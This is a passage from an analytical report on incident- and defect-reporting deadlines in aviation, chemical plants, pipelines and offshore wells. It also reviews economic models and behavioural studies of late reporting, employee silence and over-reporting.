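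Accidents have the shortest deadline. An operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them, "immediately" and by the fastest means available. According to eCFR, the same duty covers listed serious incidents such as a flight-control failure. Under eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed*, a written report on an accident is due within 10 days, while one on an incident is due only if the NTSB asks for it. "Immediately" works without a set number of hours because the operator has nothing to evaluate before reporting a crash.

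### Employee reporting without a deadline

Part 5 of Title 14 governs safety management systems, which are a company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA first applied Part 5 to airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter operators, air-tour companies and certain manufacturers, mainly those that both design and build a type of aircraft, engine or propeller.

Part 5 comes closer than section 21.3 to regulating what happens inside a manufacturer. A company must have a policy defining which hazards employees must report, and a confidential system through which they can report hazards and suggest improvements without fear of reprisal. It must name an accountable executive with final responsibility for safety, and other managers must regularly report to that person on how well the system works. A company that identifies a hazard must also notify any other business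 it deals with that could help reduce the risk.

Part 5 sets no time limit for employees to report or for their reports to reach the accountable executive. Companies can set such limits in their own policies, but Part 5 does not require them to. The only fixed interval in this area applies to companies that hold both the design and production approvals for a product. They must send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months. The agency can learn from a summary that many people are worried about the same thing, but a summary every six months is far too slow to serve as a warning.

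At the valve company, Part 5 would therefore have given the technician a safe way to report on 20 April, but it would not have set a deadline for her report.

### Protection for people who report

In aviation, many of the people best placed to report a problem also helped cause it. Suppose a mechanic cracked a wing by using the wrong tool. If he could lose his job for reporting the crack, a 72-hour deadline may not be enough to make him do it.

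European aviation law follows a policy called just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose. Under Article 16 of Regulation 376/2014, employers may not penalise workers on the basis of what they report, and nobody may use an occurrence report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Each employer must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how it will apply these principles.

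Article 16 indirectly rewards prompt reporting, although it does not say that protection expires after 72 hours. Authorities must refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learn of "only because" somebody reported them. If an inspector finds the cracked wing first, the mechanic can no longer rely on that provision. The regulation's preamble adds that someone who deliberately fails to make a required report and then appears in a colleague's report should lose protection and face penalties.

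In the United States, protection from penalties depends on reporting within a fixed period. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA since 1976, and anyone involved in aviation can send it a confidential report. NASA removes the names before it shares the information and returns a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that someone broke a rule, it will normally waive any fine or licence suspension, provided the person filed within 10 days of the violation or of when they became aware of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver is not available for crimes, accidents or people with another violation in the previous five years. The finding can still go on the person's record.

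The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) works through agreements between the FAA and a company, usually with a labour union as a third party. A committee with a representative of each party reviews employees' reports and decides what to do about them. An employee whose report is accepted generally avoids punishment by the FAA and the company. Each agreement sets its own filing period. In the model the FAA described in 2002, the period typically ran for 24 hours after the end of the duty day, but started later for someone who could not have known of the violation at the time. Reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety do not qualify.

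ASAP does more for internal escalation than ASRS. A confidential ASRS report goes to NASA and may never reach the employer in a form that identifies the aircraft. An ASAP report goes to both the company and the regulator, so both could learn within days about the crack the mechanic found.

### Whether deadlines discourage candour

A reporting deadline can give someone who misses it a reason to stay silent. Suppose the European mechanic remembers the crack on Wednesday, two days after his deadline. Reporting it now would prove that he broke the law. If nobody else has seen the crack, he may decide that silence is safer. According to the preamble to Regulation 376/2014, fear of self-incrimination and prosecution can discourage people from reporting.

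Under the aviation rules, a deadline and a promise of protection can work together. The bar on proceedings over inadvertent breaches, as worded, seems to cover a late report too, if the lateness was an honest mistake and came to light only through the report. Staff can also report matters outside the mandatory list through voluntary channels, where the 72-hour deadline does not apply. Employers must regularly tell staff what they have done in response to reports, which gives staff reason to think reporting is worth the trouble.

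The American programmes avoid more of the problem because they attach the time limit to a benefit. A pilot who files after the 10-day ASRS limit loses the waiver but commits no new offence. Before the deadline, she has good reason to file quickly because she can't be sure nobody else noticed her mistake. The weakness is that after the deadline, she has little to gain from reporting beyond helping others avoid the same error.

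Both approaches depend on staff believing that they will be protected. National criminal law can override the European bar on proceedings, injured people can still sue, and a mechanic may not know in advance whether a manager will call his mistake honest or grossly negligent. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate its effects by November 2020, but nobody can tell from its text whether mechanics trust it. There is still a strong case in principle for combining deadlines with protection, because a deadline alone does not make it safer for staff to admit a mistake.

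## Chemical plants, pipelines and offshore rigs: the rules as written

European aviation law gives a mechanic 72 hours to report a crack. The American rules for chemical plants, pipelines and offshore wells set no such deadline for individual employees, only for companies. A chemical plant has a deadline for starting an investigation, a pipeline operator for reporting a dangerous condition, and an offshore operator for finding out why a safety valve failed.

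### Chemical plants: 48 hours to start investigating

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, adopted its process safety standard in 1992. It covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas, 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires the employer to investigate every incident that resulted in a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The investigation must start as promptly as possible, and within 48 hours of the incident.

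The standard sets no time limit for a worker to tell a manager about a near miss. But the company cannot form an investigation team until somebody with authority to appoint one knows about the incident. The 48 hours therefore include the time it takes for a report to get from the control room to that person, so the limit is in effect an internal escalation deadline. It runs from the incident itself, so the company gains no extra time if the night shift doesn't report it.

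The weak point is deciding what counts as a near miss. Suppose a vessel's relief valve sticks and opens a minute after the pressure passes the level at which it should open. The operators may log this as a nuisance. If nobody asks whether the vessel could have burst, there will be no investigation, and OSHA may never find out unless an inspector reads the log.

A defect that has not yet caused an incident does not start the 48 hours. If a plant's maintenance worker tests one of the hypothetical company's valves and sees it open late, the worker's employer must correct the valve before using it again, or "in a safe and timely manner" if the employer takes steps to keep the process safe in the meantime.

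OSHA uses similar wording for most follow-up work. Employers must have a team study the hazards of each process and update the study at least every five years, and they must audit their own compliance at least every three years. They must address the team's recommendations "promptly" and resolve them in a "timely manner". They must also "promptly" resolve the findings of incident investigations and decide how to respond to each audit finding.

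Such wording lets the time vary with the job. OSHA does require a written schedule for the actions that follow a hazard study, so an inspector can hold the company to its own dates. However, the standard does not require anyone to tell a senior manager or OSHA when a date slips, and corrections can be delayed for years, as they were before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The standard is more specific about informing workers. It requires the employer to review each investigation report with all workers whose jobs the findings affect, including contractors, but again sets no deadline.

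### The EPA's version and its revisions

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme, the Risk Management Program, to protect people and the environment around chemical sites. According to eCFR's *Incident investigation*, it sets the same 48-hour limit for starting an investigation and the same duty to resolve findings "promptly".

A March 2024 amendment added a deadline for investigation reports. If an accident is serious enough to go into the plant's official accident history, the company must complete its report within 12 months, unless the authority approves an extension in writing. The report must identify root causes by a recognised method. Twelve months is a long time, and the deadline covers only the report, not fixing the problems it describes. But OSHA's standard sets no deadline for finishing, so an investigation under it that starts within 48 hours may lawfully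 continue for as long as the employer can justify.

The 12-month limit may not last. According to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, the EPA added accident-prevention requirements in 2017, withdrew many of them in 2019, restored and expanded them in 2024 and proposed a near-complete reversal in 2026. The agency announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 amendments, and it published the new proposal on 24 February 2026. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 7 August.

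According to Spencer Fane, the proposal covers 14 issues and would bring the programme closer to OSHA's standard. Complete alignment would remove the 12-month limit and keep the 48-hour one, because only the 48-hour limit appears in both. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that several of the affected obligations are not due to begin until May 2027, so companies may never have to meet them.

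### Eight hours to report a serious release

Neither 48-hour limit requires a company to notify anyone outside it. A February 2020 rule from the federal Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) does require the owner or operator of a fixed site to report any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage.

The board first proposed a deadline of four hours, but doubled it to eight after commenters generally criticised four as too short, according to *CSB Approves Final Rule on Accidental Chemical Release Reporting* (2020), a notice from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists. Companies have to report only what they already know or should have available. In its 2022 guidance, the board estimated that submitting a report would take no more than ten minutes, according to AIHA's summary, *CSB Publishes Guidance on Reporting of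 Accidental Releases* (2022).

If the paperwork takes ten minutes, a company has 7 hours and 50 minutes to find out how badly people are hurt and tell whoever files the report. It should rarely need that long if its staff know whom to call. The deadline is short because the board uses the reports to decide whether to open an investigation, and evidence at an accident site can disappear quickly.

The board's rule covers far fewer events than OSHA's investigation duty. If a near miss injures nobody and does little damage, the company must still start investigating it within 48 hours, but does not have to report it to the board.

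### The European contrast

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, which covers similar plants, sets no fixed deadline in hours for operators. After a major accident, the operator must inform the national authority "as soon as practicable" and then supply details of the circumstances, the substances involved and the emergency measures. The directive's only numerical deadline for reporting accidents applies to governments, which have at most one year to send information on the more serious ones to the European Commission.

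The directive deals with internal reporting more directly than OSHA's standard does. An operator's safety management system must include procedures for reporting, investigating and following up major accidents and near misses, particularly those in which protective measures failed, such as when a relief valve sticks. But the directive lets the operator decide the timing of those reports, subject to whatever the national authority demands. Like the British nuclear licence condition, it therefore depends on a regulator willing to challenge weak time limits.

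### Pipelines: one hour after confirmed discovery

Pipelines, which the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates, have the shortest numerical deadline in these industries. eCFR's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* requires a gas operator to telephone the National Response Center, a federal hotline, within one hour of the "confirmed discovery" of an incident. Incidents include gas releases that kill or hospitalise someone, cause property damage above a threshold that PHMSA adjusts for inflation, or involve the unintentional loss of at least three million cubic feet of gas.

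Confirmed discovery occurs when the operator can reasonably determine, from the information it has, that a reportable event has occurred, "even if only based on a preliminary evaluation". The first call can be short and partly wrong because the operator has 48 hours from confirmed discovery to confirm or correct its first estimates of casualties and gas lost, and 30 days from detecting the incident to send a written report.

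The one-hour limit runs from confirmation, however long that takes. Suppose control room staff see the pressure fall at 2 p.m. and a crew reaches the rupture at 4 p.m. The operator might claim that it had until 5 p.m. to call. PHMSA could reply that the falling pressure and calls from residents had made the rupture reasonably clear by 2.20 p.m. The rule also requires notice "at the earliest practicable moment following discovery", which gives PHMSA a second argument but no fixed time to enforce.

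Oil and other hazardous-liquid pipelines have the same one-hour and 48-hour limits, according to eCFR's *Annual, Accident, and Safety-Related Condition Reporting*. PHMSA amended the notice sections for both gas and liquids on 24 April 2026 but kept the time limits. For liquids, it withdrew the option of electronic notice because the hotline no longer accepts it.

### The backstop for dangerous conditions

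Two Department of Transportation deadlines from 1988 apply to a pipeline that has not yet failed. The operator must report a safety defect within 5 working days of determining that it exists, and no later than 10 working days after discovery. The 10-day limit is a backstop, which runs from the earlier trigger and expires even if nobody has made a determination.

Suppose a crew digs up a gas transmission line near some houses on Monday 8 June 2026 and finds that corrosion has thinned a long stretch of the pipe. An engineer must then calculate whether the remaining steel can hold the line's maximum permitted pressure. If she concludes that it can't, the reporting deadline depends on when she reached that conclusion. The deadline is counted in working days, which exclude weekends and federal holidays, including Friday 19 June.

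| Engineer reaches her conclusion | 5 working days from determination | 10 working days from discovery | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 10 June | 17 June | 23 June | 17 June |
| Monday 15 June | 23 June | 23 June | 23 June |
| Monday 20 July | 27 July | 23 June | 23 June |

The report is due on the earlier of the two dates. Until 15 June, a slower calculation makes the deadline later, but any delay after that doesn't change it. If the engineer takes until 20 July, the backstop makes the report due 34 days earlier than it would otherwise be. Without the backstop, she could take until September and the company would still be on time.

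Each limit runs from when "a representative of an operator" discovers or determines the problem, so the company cannot argue that the 10 days start only when a vice-president hears about it. Any delay in passing the news from the trench to the engineer counts against the 10 days. The limit therefore pressures companies to escalate problems quickly, without specifying who must tell whom.

The company still has a problem if the engineer has not finished by 23 June. The nuclear rule allows an interim report when an evaluation passes 60 days, but the pipeline section has no separate form for unfinished work. The company can still report the corrosion and its planned next steps, and a cautious one will. Another might wait, because the section as worded requires a report only if the condition actually exists. A company that waits has missed nothing if the pipe turns out to be thick enough, but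 its report is already late if the pipe is too thin. An explicit provision for interim reports would remove the temptation to wait, but it would also lead to more reports about harmless corrosion.

A backstop also needs a clear starting point. The gas rules define "confirmed discovery" for incidents but not plain "discovery" for dangerous conditions. In the Federal Register notice of 1988, the department responded to commenters who asked whether the 5 days start when results arrive from a "pig", an instrument that travels through the pipe looking for flaws. The department answered that the results were unlikely to be definitive, and that an operator would have to uncover the pipe or confirm the problem in some other way. This settled when a determination occurs but not whether a suspicious reading counts as discovery. If the reading does not count, a company could wait weeks before digging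 without starting either time limit.

PHMSA can at least see how long the evaluation took, because every report must give the date of discovery, the date of determination and the name of the person who made the determination. The department first proposed asking for the name of the person who discovered the condition, but accepted that the person who determined that it existed could usually explain it better. The two dates show part of the internal delay that regulators' files usually leave out. However, the operator supplies them and may disagree with its field crew about when discovery occurred.

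Companies usually do not have to report a problem if they repair it in time. In 1988, one commenter feared that this would lead companies to rush permanent repairs and make the pipeline less safe. The department responded by accepting temporary repairs that meet safety standards. That reduces the pressure to hurry a difficult job, but it also means the government hears about fewer problems.

Gas transmission lines have a stricter rule for excessive pressure. If the pressure exceeds the permitted maximum plus the margin allowed for control devices, the operator must report it within 5 calendar days of the event, even if it has fixed the cause. Counting from the event is reasonable here because instruments can record the pressure as it rises, so the operator should not need a long evaluation to know that it went too high.

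PHMSA last amended the filing section for gas on 24 April 2026. The change ended filing by fax and left e-mail as the only method, according to Nelson's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2026).

### Offshore valves and their manufacturers

Offshore wells have valves that shut off the flow of oil and gas in an emergency. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulates these wells and their valves in federal waters. According to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), the bureau's production safety rules had not had a major revision since 1988, although much of the industry had since moved into deeper water.

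When one of these valves fails, the well's operator must notify both the manufacturer and BSEE in writing within 30 days after "the discovery and identification of the failure". eCFR's *What SPPE failure reporting procedures must I follow?* defines a failure as any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its functional specification or purpose. The operator does not have to evaluate whether the failure is dangerous before giving notice.

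This is a sensible way to find bad batches, because one operator may see a single faulty valve and blame wear, while the manufacturer can compare it with valves that other customers have returned. The nuclear rule instead requires the supplier to evaluate and report defects itself. BSEE's section does not require the manufacturer to warn other customers, but BSEE receives a copy of every notice, or appoints a third party to collect them, and could spot a pattern across several operators.

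BSEE also requires the operator to ensure that an investigation and failure analysis take place within 120 days of the failure. If someone other than the manufacturer does the analysis, the operator must send the results to the manufacturer and BSEE. If the manufacturer tells the operator that it has redesigned the failed equipment, or the operator changes its own procedures because of the failure, the operator must inform BSEE within 30 days of the change.

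Read literally, the section can make the analysis due before the notice, because the 30-day limit for the notice runs from discovery of the failure and the 120-day limit for the analysis runs from the failure itself. A shut-off valve may sit open for months, so nobody notices that it has seized until the next test. If a valve fails on 1 March and a test reveals this on 10 June, the notice is due by 10 July, but the analysis of why it failed is due by 29 June, 11 days earlier. BSEE could avoid this by running both limits from discovery.

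The section's wording dates from September 2018. The text current on 6 August 2026 carries a general notice that some published changes to these regulations have not yet been incorporated.

### The limits side by side

An entry marked "indirectly" limits an external report but leaves less time for a step inside the company.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Length | Internal step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
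| Start an investigation (OSHA and EPA) | Catastrophic release or near miss | Company's investigation team | 48 hours | Yes |
| Resolve investigation findings (OSHA and EPA) | Finding | None specified | "Promptly" | Yes |
| Correct deficient equipment (OSHA) | Deficiency | None specified | Before further use, or "timely" with safeguards | Yes |
| Finish the investigation report (EPA, under revision) | Accident that enters the plant's accident history | Company's own records | 12 months | Yes |
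| Report a serious release (CSB) | Release | CSB | 8 hours | No |
| Report a major accident (Seveso III) | Accident | National authority | "As soon as practicable" | No |
| Report a pipeline incident (PHMSA) | Confirmed discovery | National Response Center | 1 hour | No |
| Update the first pipeline notice (PHMSA) | Confirmed discovery | National Response Center | 48 hours | No |
| Report a dangerous pipeline condition (PHMSA) | Determination | PHMSA, and in some cases the state | 5 working days | No |
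| Backstop for the same report (PHMSA) | Discovery | PHMSA, and in some cases the state | 10 working days | Indirectly |
| Report excessive pressure in a gas transmission line (PHMSA) | Occurrence | PHMSA, and in some cases the state | 5 calendar days | Indirectly |
| Report an offshore valve failure (BSEE) | Discovery and identification | Manufacturer and BSEE | 30 days | No |
| Analyse the valve failure (BSEE) | Failure | Manufacturer and BSEE, if someone else does the analysis | 120 days | Yes |
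| Report a design or procedure change (BSEE) | Change | BSEE | 30 days | No |

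## What incentive models and behavioural experiments say about late reports

Many deadlines in nuclear, aviation and pipeline law start when a company reaches a conclusion, and the company largely controls when that happens. Economists have modelled when a company gains by reporting a problem and when it gains by not finding out about it. Psychologists have studied people who must take bad news to a manager, and how deadlines affect procrastinators.

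### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches only some offenders. If inspectors catch one polluter in ten and fine it $1 million, a polluter that stays silent pays $100,000 on average. Polluters will confess if the fine for confessing is slightly lower than that. Pollution still costs them nearly as much, so the law deters it about as well, but inspectors no longer have to find the polluters who confess. Those polluters also pay a known amount instead of risking the $1 million fine.

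A company with a safety defect faces a similar calculation, although the defect itself may not be an offence. Let *c* be the company's cost of reporting on time, including engineers' hours and lost sales. If the company misses the deadline, the regulator finds out with probability *p* and fines it *F*. If nothing else affects the decision, the company reports when *c* < *pF*.

Suppose *c* is $200,000, *p* is 20% and *F* is $2 million. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected fine is $400,000, so the company reports. If the regulator caught only 5% of late reports, the expected fine would be $100,000 and the company would stay silent.

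A regulator can therefore lower *c* as well as raise *p* or *F*. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) generally may not publish what a company reports unless the company consents, settles, or faces a formal complaint or a public safety finding. CPSC staff must also count prompt reporting in a company's favour when they consider the company's plan for fixing the product (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2019).

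### When it pays not to know

The calculation above assumes that the company already knows about the defect. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that must pay to test a product before they know how much harm the product will cause. A company may keep a bad result to itself under voluntary disclosure, but must reveal whatever it learns under mandatory disclosure.

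A small example shows the effect. A valve will cause its buyer an average of either $2 or $6 of harm. The two amounts are equally likely, and only a test can reveal which is correct. The valves cost nothing to make, and 10,000 buyers value a harmless valve at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10. The maker's profit depends on how much harm buyers expect.

| Situation | Harm buyers expect | Best price | Profit |
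|---|---|---|---|
| Company reveals a good result | $2 | $4.00 | $16,000 |
| Company has not tested, disclosure mandatory | $4 | $3.00 | $9,000 |
| Company is silent, disclosure voluntary | $5 | $2.50 | $6,250 |
| Company reveals a bad result | $6 | $2.00 | $4,000 |

If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests earns $16,000 after a good result or $4,000 after a bad one, an average of $10,000. A company that doesn't test earns $9,000, so the test is worth $1,000. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result stays silent and earns $6,250, the same as a company that doesn't test. Testing then earns $11,125 on average, so the test is worth $4,875. A company whose test costs $1,500 would therefore run it under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure.

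The third row assumes that two-thirds of companies test. Half of the silent companies then have a bad result and half have never tested, so buyers expect harm midway between $4 and $6. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, companies with bad results can hide among companies that know nothing. If buyers knew that every company had tested, they would infer that a silent company had a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell find that either regime can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure leads to more testing while mandatory disclosure gives buyers more of the test results. More testing can also cost more than it is worth. In the example, the test is worth $2,000 to society, so a company that spent $3,000 on it to gain a commercial advantage would be wasting money.

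The result also depends on liability law. If companies pay for harm only when they were careless, the comparison between the two regimes stays the same, because in the model companies take enough care to avoid paying. If they must pay for all harm, buyers receive full compensation and stop caring about the risk, so the regimes become equivalent.

The model fits high-hazard industries imperfectly. In the model, buyers use test results to decide whether to buy. The main reason to test a relief valve is to repair it before its failure kills someone, who may not be a buyer. Polinsky and Shavell also note that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing. Nuclear plants and airlines must carry out many inspections whatever they expect to find, which reduces the danger that mandatory disclosure will discourage testing. But regulators can require only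 the tests they think of. American rules at the time required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. The danger of discouraging tests is probably greatest where companies design most of their own.

### A company that can choose when to conclude

A deadline that starts at determination also lets a company test promptly but postpone deciding what the result means. The company in the earlier example, with *c* of $200,000 and an expected fine of $400,000 for reporting late, could finish evaluating the springs in four weeks or let the work take twelve. Each extra week saves $10,000, because the engineers can work on paying orders and the valves keep selling. Taking twelve weeks instead of four therefore saves the company $80,000, and it risks no fine because the deadline has not started.

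A larger fine would not help and could make matters worse. If *F* were $500,000, the expected fine would be $100,000, and a company that concluded its springs were dangerous would stay silent and expect to lose that amount. With *F* at $2 million, it would report and lose $200,000. The larger fine makes the company report once it has reached a conclusion, but it also doubles the loss the company expects from reaching one.

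The risk of an accident, however, is a reason to report sooner. If each week carried a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $5 million, delay would cost it $50,000 a week on average and save only $10,000. Managers are therefore most tempted to wait when they think an accident is unlikely or expect someone else to pay for it.

The same example can be used to test legal remedies. Suppose the law adds a final deadline, like the one for pipelines, that falls four weeks after the first written record even if the engineers have not finished.

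| Rule | What the company postpones | Saving from eight weeks' delay | Expected fine | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline from determination | The conclusion | $80,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Backstop from first written record | The conclusion | $80,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Backstop from first written record | The record | $80,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Backstop from employee's knowledge, 2% chance of proof | The record | $80,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
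| Backstop from employee's knowledge, 10% chance of proof | The record | $80,000 | $200,000 | No |

The backstop stops the engineers from taking too long, but the company can still delay the first form. Imputed knowledge starts the backstop when the technician saw the valve open late, which deters that delay only if the regulator has a good enough chance of proving what she saw and when. In this example, the chance must exceed 4%, since 4% of $2 million is $80,000. Dated test logs and messages would help more than a stricter definition of knowledge.

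An interim report helps when the engineers have worked hard for four weeks and still don't know whether the springs are dangerous. Without one, the company must either spend $200,000 on a full report about springs that may be harmless or risk the fine. If an interim report costs $10,000, the company will file one even when the regulator catches only 1% of late reports, because the expected fine is then $20,000. A full report would be worth filing only if the regulator caught more than 10%. The evaluation could still drag on after the company files, as it can under the nuclear rule.

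Imputed knowledge can discourage testing. If the technician's observation can start the reporting clock, her employer has a reason to give her fewer valves to test. The consumer-product rules address this by also counting what the employer would have found with reasonable care, but the regulator must then be able to show what it would have found.

### Two rules that count what employees know

Section 1115.14 of Title 16, part of the consumer-product rules, combines most of these remedies. It allows 5 days for escalation and 10 days for investigation. The 5 days apply only while information is being passed up to the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. Once either of them knows, the commission immediately treats the company as knowing. When the 10 days end, it treats the company as having considered everything a diligent investigation would have found, so a company cannot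 gain time by investigating badly.

The same rules make internal delay easier to see. A full report must say when and how the company obtained its information and give a chronology that starts with the first information that led to the report. The valve company would have to disclose the technician's test in April as well as the vice-president's discovery in August. Companies write these chronologies themselves, so the commission may still need documents or witnesses to check them.

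The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives manufacturers no separate time to escalate reports internally. Under FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer has generally "become aware" of a reportable event when any of its employees becomes aware of it. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report. If a salesman hears on 20 April that a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the report is due by 20 May, even if he tells nobody at head office until June.

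A shorter limit of 5 working days applies when an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The clock starts only when a manager of regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or an employee who collects and reports adverse events, realises that action is necessary. They may realise this from any information, including an analysis of trends. Limiting the rule to these people is sensible, because a salesman can recognise a death but may be unable to tell whether a pattern of failures requires a recall. However, starting the clock at that realisation brings back part of the determination problem, because a manager who never looks at the trend may never realise that it requires action.

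The definition in eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024) still refers to an employee's knowledge. This legal trigger is clear, but the trade publication MD+DI reported that manufacturers often miss FDA deadlines because they misunderstand when the rules treat them as aware. The relevant passage gives no count, so it is better evidence that the mistake occurs than of how common it is.

### Why employees keep bad news to themselves

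In the example, the company pays the fines, while the technician has to worry about her manager, her colleagues and her job. A company may therefore want to know about a defect that the person who found it would rather not report. The economists Angelucci and Han, who model companies and employees separately, note that schemes rewarding companies for reporting wrongdoing often protect the employees involved too. Schemes that reward employees for reporting are rare and have no systematic way of deciding what should happen to the company.

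Psychologists call this reluctance the "mum effect". In an experiment reported in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970), participants learned of a telephone message for someone else who was due to take part, about either good or bad news from home. They were more likely to pass on the full message when the news was good. They had not caused the bad news, so fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation. But the message concerned a stranger's private life, and an engineer may feel a much stronger duty to mention a faulty valve.

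Studies of software projects come closer to an engineer's situation. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, surveyed 56 project managers. The managers said they biased 60% of their status reports, about twice as often to make a project look better as to make it look worse. If managers at each level add a little optimism, a serious problem can look minor by the time it reaches an executive. However, the sample was small and the managers were describing their own behaviour.

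Blame can also affect whether people report problems. In *Reporting Bad News on Software Projects*, Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) asked participants in the United States and South Korea to imagine working on a troubled project. The chance to shift blame to an outside supplier significantly affected the Americans' willingness to report the trouble, but had no significant effect among the Koreans. This gives some support to the aviation policy of protecting people who make honest mistakes, but suggests that such a policy may have less effect in some countries than in others.

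Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Common reasons included fear of seeming negative and a belief that speaking up would change nothing. The study shows that silence is common at work, but it didn't measure how often people stay silent about dangers, and 40 interviews are too few to give a reliable rate for a whole industry.

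An internal deadline might help by giving an employee an excuse to report. It is easier to tell a manager "I have to report this by Friday" than "I think your product is dangerous". This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A deadline would do little for someone who thinks managers will ignore the report or punish her for it. US law forbids consumer-product companies from firing workers for telling their employer or the government about safety violations, according to CPSC, but a worker may still fear a poor appraisal that she can't prove was retaliation.

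### Whether deadlines make people act sooner

Some reports are late simply because people put off unpleasant work. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice Under Conflict*, offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. Of those given a five-day deadline, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. The payment was the same in every case, so the shorter deadline probably stopped students from putting off the questionnaire until they forgot or lost interest.

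Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, studied 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT who had to write three papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Members of the other class chose their own dates in advance and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. Many chose dates before the end of the course, although they could have chosen the last day. The class with fixed deadlines received slightly higher grades, about 89 compared with 86. Everyone in a class had the same rule, so other differences between the classes could explain some of the gap.

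In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 students to find errors in three texts, with a penalty for each day of delay. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own deadlines found fewer, and those with one final deadline found the fewest. This suggests that companies should not leave every team to choose its own time limits. It also supports setting a limit for each stage of an evaluation rather than one distant deadline for the whole evaluation.

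A later field experiment complicates the case for deadlines. In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022) invited people to complete a survey that would earn money for charity, giving them a week, a month or no deadline. People were least likely to respond when given a month, perhaps because they felt that they could wait, and most likely to respond when given no deadline. This conflicts with Tversky and Shafir's experiment, in which having no deadline reduced responses. But in both experiments a short deadline produced more responses than a long one, which is a reason to be wary of long deadlines.

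All these participants knew exactly what they had to do. A technician who sees a valve open late must first decide whether she has anything to report, and a deadline won't help if she doesn't realise that she does. She may also need a manager's permission to spend time on the report, and she will still work with that manager after submitting it. A student returning a questionnaire has none of these problems. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that a short deadline will speed up a report someone already intends to make. They don't show how many days it would save in a chemical plant or an AI company, or whether it would get a frightened employee to report.

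### Too many reports

The main drawback of stricter deadlines is that people may report almost everything. In the example, an interim report costs $10,000 and the expected fine for missing a required report is $400,000. A company that considers only these costs will file whenever it thinks a problem has more than a 2.5% chance of being reportable, since 2.5% of $400,000 is $10,000. At that threshold, 39 out of 40 reports would be about problems that didn't have to be reported.

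*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models this problem in banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. If the fine for failing to report is too high, banks report transactions that they hardly suspect, so the authorities receive more reports but can no longer tell which ones matter.

Suppose a safety office receives 8 reports a week, of which 4 describe real dangers, and has time to examine 10. It will find all 4. Now suppose a stricter deadline raises the number of reports to 40, of which 5 describe real dangers. If the office picks 10 at random, it will find only 1.25 of the dangers on average, even though employees have reported more of them. To find 4 on average, it must either examine 32 reports or have a quick way to pick out the serious ones.

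CPSC advises companies, "when in doubt, report", and says that many of the reports it receives require no corrective action. That may be acceptable if it means hearing early about the defects that do. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* describes a more harmful effect in medicine, where risk managers at clinics may report an injury before anyone knows whether a device played a part. The FDA's database then lists devices that happened to be in the room, which makes it harder to tell which ones injure patients.

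Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. They checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89% were false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants in a laboratory task responded to about the same proportion of alarms as were genuine. People who expect three alarms in four to be false may therefore ignore most of them, including some of the real ones.

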